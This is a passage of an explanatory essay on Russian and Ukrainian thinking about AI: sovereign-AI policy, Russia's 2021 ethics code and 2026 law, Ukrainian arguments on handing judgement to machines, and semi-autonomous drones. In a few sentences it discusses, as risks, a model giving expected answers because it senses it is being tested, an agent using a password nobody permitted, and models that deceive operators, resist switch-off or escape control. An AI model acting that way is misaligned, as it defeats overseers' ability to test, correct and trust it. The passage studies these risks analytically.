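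In a companion article, Belobragina (2025) adopts Bostrom's classification of existential risks, which puts AI among the technological risks that people create. She lists the dangers of a superintelligence much as he does, including unlimited copying, a sudden jump in ability and a machine that sets its own goals. In response, she proposes studying what people now value, basing ethical algorithms on the results, and checking training data for prejudice.

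This would give developers values to aim for, but not a way to make a capable system pursue them once it could gain by ignoring them, which is the harder part of the alignment problem. The idea of weak autonomy does not help with that part. Bostrom's machine for calculating pi has only weak autonomy, since its makers chose its goal, but it is dangerous because of the means it chooses.

### The posthumanist reply

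Posthumanists reject the starting point of all these defences. Rostova objects in *Critical Analysis of the Philosophical Foundations of Posthumanism* that posthumanists move the human being from the centre to the periphery, as one minority among animals, objects and machines. Francesca Ferrando, a philosopher at New York University, defends such a move in *Who is afraid of artificial intelligence?* (2025). Her article appeared in *Chelovek* ("The Human"), the Moscow journal that had published Kutyrev's article on labour.

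Ferrando argues that technology already supports the foundations of human life, so in a sense it has taken over. In Ferrando's view, the danger comes from the intentions of the people who build and use AI, and stories that portray AI as an enemy help to create one. Ferrando concludes that humanity can save itself only by understanding itself as part of a planet and its ecological and technological networks.

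If people have always been partly technological, there is no pure human being for Kutyrev to preserve. He could reply that belonging to a network is different from dissolving in it, and Ferrando, who also wants humanity to survive, needs that distinction too. The point about stories is somewhat persuasive, since language models learn from what people write about machines. But good intentions are not enough to prevent harm, since the makers of the pi machine need not have meant any.

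### A disaster that people would choose

English-language writers on AI risk also worry about the loss of human agency. Their usual definition of existential catastrophe includes cases in which a population survives but can never again direct its own affairs. They would object that this population had lost its future, whereas Kutyrev would say that it was no longer human.

The practical difference appears if alignment succeeds. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose work Belobragina discusses, proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences and learn them chiefly from human behaviour. If people keep handing over decisions to save effort, such a machine may reasonably infer that they prefer this and take over more. People would then be turning into the consumers that Kutyrev described, even though nobody had lost control in the usual sense.

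Russell saw this problem, which he called enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he doubted that engineering could solve it and called for a cultural movement to teach people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence. His proposal is close to the council's appeal to each person's will, but Russell also wants controllable machines, and he does not base the movement on faith or on Russia.

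## Russian policy and the values of AI models

President Putin spoke at AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, in Moscow on 26 November 2026. The World Russian People's Council warned that day against trusting machines with personal choices, but Putin had different concerns. Vedomosti reported him as saying that everyone would have to learn to work with AI, and he wanted that AI to be Russian.

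### Two dangers from abroad

One of his reasons was that someone abroad could cut Russia off. According to Kommersant, he said the country must not end up in a situation where outsiders "press a button and everything stops working", or where they secretly use a program for their own ends. He mentioned foreign partners who "simply left" and put Russian businesses in difficulty, evidently meaning the companies that withdrew after the invasion of Ukraine.

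Any country that rents its AI runs this risk. Large models usually run on their developers' computers and people use them over the internet, so a developer can close users' accounts, or a government can order it to. A country that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can't be cut off this way, but secret use remains a risk because nobody can yet inspect the billions of numbers in a model and rule out hidden behaviour.

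The other reason he gave was that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly suggests them to millions of people and shapes their consciousness. Kommersant reported that he called this a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking" and urged scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models. Vesti reported that he also said science had this year confirmed what people had previously only sensed.

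Putin was making two claims, that models carry values and that users absorb them. There is decent evidence for the first. *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World* (Mikhailovsky and Seredkina, 2025) cites Liu and colleagues, who found that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen avoid confrontation and soften their disagreement, while Western models are more direct. There is less evidence for the second claim. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote a short text about social media with help from a model that favoured one side, and afterwards their own opinions leaned the same way. The shift was measured straight after a single writing task, so it doesn't show that models can change a national consciousness, but it does give Putin's worry some basis.

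A Russian model would influence Russians in the same way as a foreign one, and nothing in this evidence suggests otherwise. Putin seemed to be counting on this, since he said that Russia should prove the advantage of its own values as well as preserve its identity.

### Whose values, and whether any will hold

Putin asked whose intentions an AI model should pursue. This is separate from the question alignment researchers ask, which is whether developers can get a model to pursue what they intend. A foreign model might spread its developer's values in Russia by doing exactly what the developer wants. Even a model built in Russia from Russian texts might pursue something that none of its makers wanted.

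The official account mostly takes the technical part for granted. It supposes that a model trained on Russian values will have Russian values. But absorbing an assumption from training data is different from acting on it dependably. Suppose a model gives approved answers to 99% of questions about family and patriotism, and ten million people each ask it one such question a day. It will give

0.01 × 10 million = 100,000

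unapproved answers every day. Answers are also the easier part. An agent that speaks warmly of mercy may still use a password nobody allowed it to use, and a capable model might give the expected answers because it has worked out that someone is testing it.

Some of Putin's remarks bear on the risk of losing control of AI. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that AI had reached a qualitatively different level of autonomy, and Kommersant reported his call for legal rules on AI agents. He wanted critical infrastructure protected, but without "excessive bans", according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. He also said that Russia should set its own standards for the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. Such standards could include tests for loss of control. But setting them in Russia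 does not make it easier to determine whether a model would resist being corrected, which is the same technical question there as in the United States.

### The code of 2021

Russia's first general statement on these matters was a voluntary code of AI ethics that large companies, including Sberbank and Yandex, signed in October 2021. Under the code, developers should respect cultural and linguistic diversity, national identity and the traditions of different peoples. They should also assess risks throughout a system's life and watch for harm over the short, medium and long term. Under the same code, decisions about AI that significantly affect society should rest on an interdisciplinary forecast of the consequences, including changes in the society's values.

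The code denies that AI systems have moral autonomy and places all responsibility for them on people. Soviet writers who thought the danger of machines came from their users would have agreed. This similarity is weak evidence that they influenced the code, because UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics also keeps responsibility with humans, and Mikhailovsky and Seredkina describe it as a model for the Russian framework.

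The clause in Russia's AI ethics code on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is the part of the code most similar to English-language writing on existential risk. It encourages developers to cooperate in finding out how general or "strong" AI might be created and in preventing the threats it could bring. It also says the state should control the use of such AI, but doesn't explain how the state would control a system more intelligent than its officials.

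Companies may sign a voluntary code to put off binding rules, a practice that critics elsewhere call ethics washing. The dates are consistent with this motive, since Russia had no general law on AI models until nearly five years after the code. Maslova and colleagues, in a 2022 passage that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina quote, say that the code sets priorities "in the absence of large-scale legislative regulation". That description fits a stopgap as well as a delaying tactic, and the five-year gap doesn't show which the signatories intended.

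Mikhailovsky and Seredkina come close to making this criticism themselves. Following two other Russian authors, they write that ethics in Russia acts as "a protective barrier against external standards" and helps to legitimise domestic reforms. Their point concerns foreign rules more than Russian ones. It also seems to conflict with their statement that Russian theory and practice are largely oriented towards international standards. Perhaps both are true, if Russia accepts non-binding international principles and uses its own code to reject binding external rules.

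### The law of 2026

The history of the binding law supports the critics better than the code does. Experts heavily criticized the digital ministry's bill. In June 2026 the government produced a new version which, according to RT, shifted from strictly regulating the industry to stimulating it. Elena Butaeva, a lawyer at the Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University in Kaliningrad, counted eight articles removed from the bill, all of them substantial. The earlier text had described several parties, but she found that the final one deals with developers, touches on website owners and leaves out users. She believes that deputies hurried because the industry had asked them not to hold up development.

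Putin signed the law on 26 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 March 2027. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, its stated aims are to speed up the development and use of large foundation models, secure technological independence, protect people, society and the state when such models are used, and make government more efficient and the economy more innovative.

Germogen Pospelov told the Academy of Sciences that artificial intelligence did not exist and never would. Forty years later, Russian law defines it as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and in some cases exceeds them. Given this definition, Butaeva asks whether AI might stop being an object of the law and become a legal subject with its own duties. But the Civil Code has not changed, so for now only people and organisations can be held legally responsible for what a machine does.

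The law creates two special categories, the sovereign model and the national model. The developer of a national model must be a Russian legal entity, which may be a private company. Officials use "sovereign" to imply something more demanding. After a Kremlin meeting in April, www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that Putin wanted the full cycle of developing and training foundation models to proceed without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. That was a political aim, and a legal test would have to be more exact. Almost every AI laboratory builds on shared software and published research, so very few models anywhere would pass a strict test of sovereignty.

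Developers have to confirm that a large model complies with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include human rights, patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family, creative labour, mercy, collectivism and the priority of the spiritual over the material. A developer could check fairly easily whether a model insults the family, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to put the spiritual first, or which answer is right when collectivism and individual rights conflict.

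Developers and website owners must also label material made with AI. In return, developers may train models on lawfully obtained copyrighted works, which Butaeva says shocked authors and producers.

These obligations apply to models with at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. That is a low bar. Training takes roughly six steps of arithmetic per parameter for each word or part of a word. A model that just met the threshold and learned from ten trillion words would need

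6 × 1 billion × 10 trillion = 6 × 10²² steps.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational steps, about 170 times the Russian threshold. The Russian threshold therefore covers models that are far too weak to escape human control but can still write text the state might consider unpatriotic. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reports that the law does not affect open models either. If that includes foreign ones, a Russian company can download an American or Chinese model with its values unchanged, which seems to defeat one of the law's purposes.

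The duties that Butaeva and Parlamentskaya Gazeta describe do not require developers to find out whether a model would deceive its operators, resist being switched off or pursue a goal nobody gave it. The aim of protecting people and the state is broad enough to cover these dangers, and the president and government may issue further rules for defence, public security and law enforcement. Butaeva says nobody knows what developers will do as they improve a machine's ability to teach itself, and she raises this as a difficulty for lawyers, who have to define something that keeps changing.

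### A philosophical defence of sovereign AI

Alexander Mikhailovsky, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, and Elena Seredkina, of Perm's polytechnic university, offer the fullest philosophical case for the Russian approach. They start from "responsible innovation", a European idea that researchers should anticipate a technology's effects and involve the public in shaping it. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina argue that this procedure presupposes a liberal democracy, in which autonomous individuals settle what is good by discussing it, and so is less neutral than it looks. They say that people in China understand the good as harmony maintained by virtuous officials, while people in Russia understand it as the collective good and national sovereignty.

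They cite Corrêa and colleagues' review of AI guidelines as support, reading it as showing no global consensus. They also cite a study of more than sixty national and corporate AI strategies. Nearly 80% of these mentioned diversity and inclusion, but only about 20% described how to achieve them.

They propose a "multipolar architecture of responsibility" in place of a universal ethics. It would combine a minimal set of principles that everyone accepts, ways of translating values between cultures, and institutions spread among several centres of power so that none dominates. Each society would develop AI according to its own idea of the good.

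René von Schomberg, who helped develop the idea of responsible innovation, has objected that technological sovereignty means state control and a retreat from the open economy. He also thinks it leads to an ethics that sets prohibitions but no goals. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina reply that a sovereign country does not have to make everything itself, and that a state can pursue political aims through technology without being nationalist. They describe Russian sovereign AI as a framework in which government, industry and science work together, and complain that foreign observers see only the state. Their main example of this cooperation is the code of 2021.

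The reply to von Schomberg is sound but incomplete. The EU also worries about depending on American technology, and few people call that nationalism. However, the Kremlin's April demand for a full domestic cycle is close to what he feared.

The phrase "each society" raises a bigger difficulty. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina concede that Russian society has practically no part in decisions about science and technology, and that the country's AI ethics relies on experts and administrators. If the public has no say, the collective good is whatever those officials declare it to be. They warn that public discussion in Europe can become a way to lend legitimacy to decisions already made, but that danger is surely greater where officials can skip the discussion. Their architecture would protect Russia's values from EU influence, but it gives no recourse to Russians who disagree with the official list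 of values.

They also conclude too much from the lack of consensus. Disagreement between countries about inclusion doesn't show that no standard could suit them all, and on some questions they have good reason to agree. A model that escaped its operators would be dangerous under both a Confucian government and a liberal one. Preventing such escapes could be part of their minimal set of principles, but the institutions meant to keep several powers in balance would then have to inspect each power's models, which sovereign AI makes harder.

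### Did ideas drive the policy?

There is little evidence that Russian philosophy shaped these measures. The code draws on UNESCO. The 2022 decree credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Judaism with forming traditional values and gives Orthodoxy a special role, so religion has clearly influenced the official vocabulary. But the decree does not mention Fedorov, Vernadsky or Ilyenkov, and neither Butaeva nor the press reports of Putin's speech suggest that the law or the speech mentions them.

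Mikhailovsky and Seredkina provide the most telling evidence, perhaps unintentionally, that the Russian code did not come from a philosophy. They call its ethical part remarkably concise and "largely declarative", and they turn to the history of Russian philosophy of technology, beginning with the engineer Peter Engelmeyer, for ideas that might guide its future development. The code would probably not need philosophers to supply these ideas if it had been based on a philosophy from the start.

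Putin's phrase "sovereignty of our thinking" resembles Dugin's complaint about a borrowed mind, and the Izborsky Club receives official funding. But similar wording does not establish who influenced whom. Putin could have decided to back Russian companies for other reasons and then found the language of identity useful, and writers close to power also borrow language from presidents.

On some points, Russian policy directly contradicts the regional thinkers. Kutyrev dreaded a world in which machines did people's work, but the Russian government wants them to do it because the population is shrinking and workers are scarce in Siberia and the Arctic. Vedomosti reported Putin's remark that AI could help Russia overcome its demographic limits. He came closest to Kutyrev's view at the same conference in 2025, when he warned against excessive use of AI in areas such as education, according to TASS's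 *Putin does not use AI in his daily routine*.

Sanctions largely explain Russia's fear that foreigners could switch off the AI it depends on. Putin cited the departure of foreign companies, and a government with no interest in philosophy would have drawn the same lesson. But sanctions are not the full explanation, since the national AI strategy already listed technological sovereignty among its principles in 2019, when the Western sanctions imposed after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 were much milder than the later ones. Military planning is a separate motive. The April meeting tied AI to national defence, and no army wants to depend on a model that an enemy can switch off. Putin also once said that whoever monopolised AI would rule the world. RBC reported that he revised this in November, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems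 work together.

A shortage of computing power would explain a different part of the policy. NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* reported Putin's argument in 2025 that more nuclear energy would let Russia keep expanding its computing power, and a year later he proposed a partnership between the state and private companies to build data centres quickly. Export controls have made advanced chips hard for Russia to buy. A government short of chips has good reason to subsidise developers and cut the articles that would have burdened them. But scarcity is a poor reason to train models from scratch. If a model learned from ten trillion words, retraining it on another ten billion takes about a thousandth as much computing power. Russia could therefore save a great deal of computing power by adapting foreign open models to its own values, which is roughly what Dugin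 accuses Russian companies of doing.

The requirement that AI models uphold the priority of the spiritual over the material makes sense as a way to control information, not as a response to sanctions or scarce chips. The Russian state already blocks foreign social networks and punishes people for contradicting its account of the war. Chatbots now answer many of the questions that people once took to search engines and newspapers, so it would be surprising if the state left them alone. Putin has proposed a milder measure than a block for phones. Buyers would see a screen offering a choice of AI apps, some of them Russian, where they might otherwise find a single foreign one already installed. Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition site, read this as a hint that Russians should use domestic models from the start. The screen alone is weak evidence of an attempt to steer users, since the EU requires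 similar screens for browsers and search engines on competition grounds, but it looks more like one when combined with the duty to conform to official values.

The reported duties concern which values a model supports, and Putin complained about foreign values in particular. A policy against manipulation would forbid any model, including Russian ones, from covertly steering its users, and would let outsiders check. Officials may still sincerely believe in the values they promote and want to protect people from manipulation.

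Control of information therefore best explains the rules on values, while sanctions and defence explain most of the rest. The regional traditions may matter more from now on. Izvestia reported that Putin wants to update the national AI strategy to run until 2036. Before March 2027, those drafting the tests for AI models will also have to decide what a model must say about labour, family or the human soul to pass. If they turn to Kutyrev or the Church, that influence should be visible in the text of the tests.

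## Ukrainian philosophers on handing judgement to machines

Russian officials want AI models to carry Russian values, but several Ukrainian philosophers fear that people will stop judging for themselves, whatever values the models carry. In articles from 2024 to 2026, they argue that people who are tired of deciding let machines judge for them, and so lose the ability to judge, which made them free. They draw on different traditions, and some of their Ukrainian colleagues disagree with them.

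### The argument from fatigue

The fullest philosophical version is *Відчуження раціональності* ("The Alienation of Rationality") by Vyshynskyi (2024), which appeared in *Filosofska Dumka*, the journal of the Institute of Philosophy in Kyiv. It is an essay full of allusions to Nietzsche, Ernst Jünger and H. G. Wells, and the reader has to pick the steps out from among them. Together with what later papers add, they run roughly as follows:

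1. Thinking is tiring, and responsibility for a decision is frightening.
2. People therefore welcome whatever will decide for them, and call the result comfort.
3. Machines can now take over judgement as well as labour, and are beginning to set goals.
4. People lose a capacity that they stop using.
5. Freedom depends on being able to tell true from false and to choose one's own ends.
6. People who hand over their judgement therefore lose their freedom, although nobody has taken it from them.

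Kutyrev argued along similar lines about labour. The first two steps of Vyshynskyi's argument are much older than computers. In 1784 Immanuel Kant blamed laziness and cowardice for people's willingness to let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. People have had books, pastors and doctors for centuries without losing the ability to judge, so the argument needs a reason why AI is different. Vyshynskyi gives one in the third step: unlike a book, a machine that programs itself may adopt goals that conflict with those of its makers.

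In his most original point, he suggests that once people had gone too far, asking whether they had would seem ridiculous to them, or would not occur to them. This would explain why a society might lose its judgement without anyone becoming alarmed. But people also stop asking about a danger when it turns out to be imaginary, so their silence alone cannot show which has happened.

His evidence is thin. He cites the 2022 round of PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, as showing that scores fell in every country. The average did fall sharply, but Japan and Singapore improved in some subjects, and pupils took the test after the pandemic had disrupted their schooling and before ChatGPT came out. He also blames emoji and "reactions" for a rapid decline in written language, without citing a study. His idea about how users adapt to machines is more interesting. He thinks platforms introduced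 emoji and reactions to teach algorithms to recognise emotion, and that people then simplified themselves to suit the algorithms.

The essay's conclusion is also in tension with its alarm. Vyshynskyi ends by suggesting that thinking, by which he means creating meanings and choosing the purpose of one's own existence, makes us human, and that reason in the narrow sense does not. If so, people could hand much of their reasoning to machines and keep what makes them human. To justify the alarm, he would have to show that people who stop reasoning also stop creating meanings, but he mostly leaves this as a question.

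### Officials who only sign

Liashko (2025) applies the argument to politics in *Розвиток і трансформація постдемократії* ("The Development and Transformation of Post-Democracy"). The British political scientist Colin Crouch used "post-democracy" for a system that keeps its elections and parliaments while elites and professional persuaders make most of the decisions. Liashko thinks such a system suits human nature, and cites *Escape from Freedom*, in which the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued that people find freedom a burden and look for someone to relieve them of it.

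Liashko's own example shows how people might lose control inside an office. Officials already delegate some of their duties to software. If a citizen complained that someone had altered information online, a program could judge whether the complaint was credible, select the evidence and propose a solution. A human official would still have to sign, but would know only what the program had supplied. If the earlier version existed only in electronic form, the official might have nothing to compare the current one with. Lem's advisers were in much the same position when they approved the tooth medicine.

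Nobody in such an office need be lazy. Suppose the program is right 98 times in 100 and an official takes five minutes to check one of its answers. The official then has to check 50 answers, on average, to find one mistake, which takes

50 × 5 = 250 minutes,

or more than four hours. An energetic and conscientious official with other work to do might reasonably stop checking. Fatigue may speed up the surrender of judgement, but a fairly reliable machine and a heavy workload are enough to cause it.

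One of Liashko's own memories also does not fit the fatigue argument well. As a student he worked in a sugar factory, where five men ran the marmalade line until the owners replaced them with one trained operator on one and a half times a worker's wage, cutting the line's wage bill by 70%. The workers had not grown tired of anything, and they did not make the decision. Employers or ministries may hand over much of what people lose to machines.

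The rest of the article is less careful. Liashko holds that a perfectly rational machine without empathy is bound to conclude that humanity lives wrongly, and will eventually reduce people to animals or exterminate them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this. Liashko also writes that only 5–6% of people in England vote in elections, but turnout in the 2024 British general election was about 60%. He relies on *AI 2027*, a scenario by American forecasters, for the date by which a machine might control information, so part of his picture comes from English-language writing.

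### Which judgements to keep

If handing some decisions to machines would be ruinous, people need a way to tell which ones. In *AI and Human Responsibility*, Kuzmenko, Khalipova and Lesnikova (2026) distinguish instrumental rationality, which finds means to ends and can be built into a machine, from the spiritual rationality of human beings. Most of the article summarises other people's ideas, including Fromm's proposal for a Supreme Cultural Council to advise governments, Hans Jonas's ethics for a technological age, and Yuval Noah Harari's complaint that humanity is better at gaining power than wisdom.

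The Ukrainian part of the argument comes from Serhii Krymskyi, a Kyiv philosopher who died in 2010. He warned that people who equate humanity with intelligence overlook morality, and then see a machine as a rival to the whole person. Bostrom would agree that intelligence does not guarantee goodness, though his conclusion was about machines rather than people. Kuzmenko and colleagues say that distinguishing intelligence from morality makes it possible to specify "red lines" for AI, but they do not specify any.

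Pavlov (2026), who teaches music at an arts academy in Kyiv, draws mostly on foreign research in an article on the alienation of creative and scholarly autonomy. He argues that people may delegate technical and preparatory work and the generation of variants, but must choose the problem, select what matters and make the final interpretation themselves. When they give these up, he writes, technology begins to save thinking instead of time. He also blames the design of chatbots that say "I" and sound sympathetic, because it makes people readier to accept their judgement, so that giving way feels like working with a competent colleague.

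This is the most usable test in these papers, but preparation and judgement are harder to separate than it suggests. Suppose a historian has 2,000 letters and asks a model to pick out the 40 most relevant. The historian reads and interprets those 40 without help but never sees the other 1,960. Pavlov would probably count this as giving up selection, yet he treats summarising as support, even though a summary of a single letter also leaves things out. The historian could read a random sample of the rejected letters to see roughly what the model discarded.

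Hrechukha, Pavlenko and Butko (2026), in *The Erosion of Subjectivity*, put more of the burden on designers. They warn of "moral deskilling", a loss of moral competence through lack of practice, and criticise current regulation, including the EU's AI Act. They propose "friction-by-design", which means deliberately making a system less smooth so that it supports a person's judgement without replacing it. For example, a program might prompt officials for their own view before showing its recommendation. A ministry that bought the program to save time would be tempted to turn this step off, because it would slow the office down.

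Another Ukrainian paper, *Artificial intelligence as a factor in the transformation of contemporary cognitive practices*, concludes that AI cannot replace researchers in setting goals or taking responsibility for results. Even if that is true, it does little to stop people from handing these tasks to AI, because people often accept a poor substitute when it is cheap.

### What Kyiv's older thinkers left behind

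Kyiv had its own tradition of thinking about minds and machines, which would have been a natural starting point for these writers. *Evald Ilyenkov's legacy in Ukraine* (Alushkin and Pikhorovich, 2024) describes how Ilyenkov's ideas took root there. Ilyenkov complained that Moscow graduates laughed when it was suggested they work on dialectics, while in Kyiv the department of dialectics was the students' favourite. Valeriy Bosenko and his student Anatoliy Kanarskiy built a system of circles in which young people taught themselves philosophy by arguing. When Ilyenkov visited in October 1969, members of one circle told him he was their ideal. He asked them not to make him an idol and gave them a reading list from Plato to Lenin.

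People who fear losing their judgement could do as the circles do and exercise it regularly in front of others who will object. Alushkin and Pikhorovich say the circles still meet. They also think that Ilyenkov's satire on cybernetics was aimed at Viktor Glushkov, the planner of the OGAS network, and that Ilyenkov misjudged him. Glushkov had studied Hegel at school, believed that cyberneticists needed philosophy, and invited circle members to his home.

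Mykola Amosov (1913–2002), a heart surgeon who also ran a department of biological cybernetics in Kyiv, was another patron of the circles. His view of the mind was very different from Ilyenkov's. In *Modelling of Thinking and the Mind* (1965) he proposed reproducing mental processes in a network whose nodes stood for things, actions and feelings. Activity spread between nodes along connections of different strengths. A separate mechanism strengthened the most active node and damped the rest, which gave the network something like attention. Nodes for pleasant and unpleasant feelings influenced what the network did next. In the 1970s his department used such a network to steer a small wheeled robot.

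If Amosov was right that judgement, including feeling, is a process engineers can build, Vyshynskyi's closing questions, such as whether a machine can laugh or feel awe at the stars, have no guaranteed answer. But the fear of dependence would remain, because people can lose the habit of judging for themselves, whether or not the machine really judges. Neither Vyshynskyi nor Liashko cites Amosov or Ilyenkov. They rely much more on Nietzsche, Wells and Fromm, so the argument from fatigue draws little on the Kyiv tradition.

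Ukrainian posthumanists place less importance on the individual who judges. In *Human, Artificial Intelligence and the Extimacy of the Unconscious*, Perepelytsia and Pavlenko use the psychoanalysis of Jacques Lacan to argue that language models give people access to a collective unconscious while removing individual responsibility for the meanings produced. They agree that this alienates people, but they take it as a reason to rethink philosophy without humans at the centre. Oleg Bazaluk, the Ukrainian philosopher who founded the journal *Philosophy and Cosmology*, treats inert, living and intelligent matter as successive stages of one evolution, a scheme that recalls Vernadsky. Machines that took over reasoning might count as another stage in this scheme. Vyshynskyi fears the same prospect, in which technology bypasses humanity as a less efficient stage.

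Nazip Khamitov, of the same institute as Vyshynskyi, hopes that people and machines will evolve together. In an article on human interaction with AI, Khamitov (2026) rejects both the belief that AI will destroy humanity and the belief that it will solve every problem. He harshly criticizes students who present a chatbot's text as their own, saying they turn themselves into its relays. But he wants engineers to try to create an artificial subject with self-awareness and free choice. People would raise it more than program it, until it was capable of compassion. It would carry out human goals and later propose its own.

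Vyshynskyi lists machines that set their own goals among the dangers, while Khamitov sees them as part of the solution. Most alignment researchers would side with Vyshynskyi, because a being with free choice can choose badly. Its good behaviour while people were raising it would prove as little as the good behaviour of Bostrom's pi-calculating machine. Khamitov also says present-day AI cannot produce algorithms, which is out of date now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

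### Can delegation make people more capable?

The main objection to this argument is that people have always extended their powers by delegating. Writing reduced how much people had to remember, and made law and science possible. In Odesa, Lykhatskyi and Chorna defend AI as a "cognitive extension", citing a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In that paper, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he needs to remember and looks up a museum's address in his notebook, where other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job as memory, so it is part of Otto's mind.

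The comparison supports the objection less than it seems to. Otto wrote the notebook himself, whereas a language model supplies judgements that its user never made. Clark and Chalmers also required that Otto accept what he reads in the notebook more or less automatically. That is harmless for a stored address. But a person who accepts a model's moral advice in the same way brings the model closer to meeting their condition by doing what Vyshynskyi feared.

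English-language researchers have tried to measure the effects of delegation. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people and found weaker connectivity in those who wrote essays with ChatGPT than in those who wrote unaided. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) asks whether compassion and moral reasoning might also weaken from lack of practice, but notes that the long-term effects are unknown. The MIT recordings do not settle this question, because a brain naturally does less when a tool does part of the task.

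Two other studies bear more directly on the fourth step, and their findings point in opposite directions. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the clinics may explain the drop. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that they made better and more original decisions after programs began to beat them.

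The most likely explanation for the difference is that Go players study with programs but must choose every move of a real game themselves, while the doctors had the tool available for much of their ordinary work. If so, people lose judgement when they stop practising it, but they can use a machine without stopping. This supports distinguishing between kinds of delegation, as Pavlov tries to do, over treating every transfer to a machine as a surrender of judgement.

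Some people do hand over personal decisions. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when the subject was relationships, and their share had grown over time. Users also rated such conversations more highly than others, as one would expect from the argument from fatigue.

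The English-language work tends to treat the loss of judgement as a safety problem. *The Generational Long View of AI*, for instance, focuses on preserving the abilities people and institutions need to oversee AI. On this view, an incompetent overseer is dangerous because the machine may do something wrong. For Vyshynskyi, losing judgement would matter even if the machine never made a mistake.

### The state's gradual approach

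Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published a roadmap for regulating AI in October 2023 and a fuller White Paper in June 2024. The ministry proposed starting with voluntary measures and later passing a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. The first stage included guidance for particular professions, a "sandbox" where companies could test products under supervision, and a method for assessing a system's effects on human rights. In December 2024 fourteen technology companies signed a voluntary code of conduct. The ministry chose this approach because it did not want to burden a wartime industry with rules too early, but companies that hoped to sell in Europe had to prepare for European rules. As a candidate for EU membership, Ukraine will also have to adopt EU law.

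None of these reasons has to do with tired citizens, but the philosophers' concern does appear in the law that Ukraine is preparing to copy. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and to disregard or override that output. This comes close to Liashko's worry about the official who only signs, although being aware of a bias does not give an official more time to check. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which include these duties, to December 2027 and August 2028.

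In September 2025 the ministry added an AI assistant to Diia, the government's online portal, and called this a step towards an "agentic state", in which AI agents would carry out services for citizens. One of the assistant's first tasks was to issue income certificates. By Pavlov's test, issuing certificates is technical work, and nobody's freedom depends on a person doing it. Deciding a disputed claim for a disability pension would be different, because someone has to judge which evidence matters.

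Some academics want Ukraine to have its own ethics of AI. Shein (2026), in *Philosophical Analysis of the Relationship Between Human and Machine Morality*, calls for a national model that combines international experience with local culture. Shein holds that machines cannot be moral because they have no subjective experience, so responsibility remains with people. Shein also notes that Ukrainian scholars concentrate on standards, institutional controls and users' ethical literacy. This focus helps explain why the argument from fatigue has had so little influence on policy, since that argument gives officials a warning but few instructions. A national model would also have to specify who decides what local culture requires. Russia has settled that question by decree, with a list of approved values.

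### Drones that finish the attack

The White Paper left defence out, as the AI Act does, and it is in defence that Ukraine has gone furthest in giving machines decisions. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Ukrainian companies therefore make modules that let the pilot mark a target on the screen, after which software follows it and steers the drone in. Kateryna Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Taking the middle of each range, a unit needs on average

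1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 7 drones

for each hit without it, and

1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3 drones

with it. An army short of people and equipment can hardly turn that down.

In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, as Ukrainian developers usually stress. Other systems leave less to the pilot. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that, according to its makers, the Saker Scout drone had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* described small groups of drones that, after a person had approved an attack, coordinated automatically to determine when to strike and which drone would do it. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister responsible for the gradual approach to civilian AI, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". He became minister of defence in January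 2026.

Soldiers give the last seconds of an attack to software because the enemy has cut the link, so the argument from fatigue explains little of this, though they are certainly tired. Vyshynskyi's account is closer. He compares the race to build AI with the nuclear arms race, and says that people locked in a struggle with one another do not hesitate to give up the keys to their own reason. Khamitov, writing in the fifth year of the full-scale war, discusses the weapons themselves. He describes one side building attack drones with AI and the other building interceptors with AI, with the defence always arriving late and people dying in the meantime. He dreads what would happen if states ran weapons of mass destruction on the same principle.

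His alternative is ethical self-control, first by the people who make and use AI and eventually by the machines themselves. An army under attack cannot wait for machines to become capable of this, so for now it depends on people. A pilot who selects and marks a vehicle has exercised judgement, even if software flies the drone for the last few hundred metres. If software proposes the targets and the pilot has a few seconds to confirm each one, the pilot is in the position of Liashko's official, but has less time and cannot reverse a mistake.

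## Polish and Czech research within the alignment field

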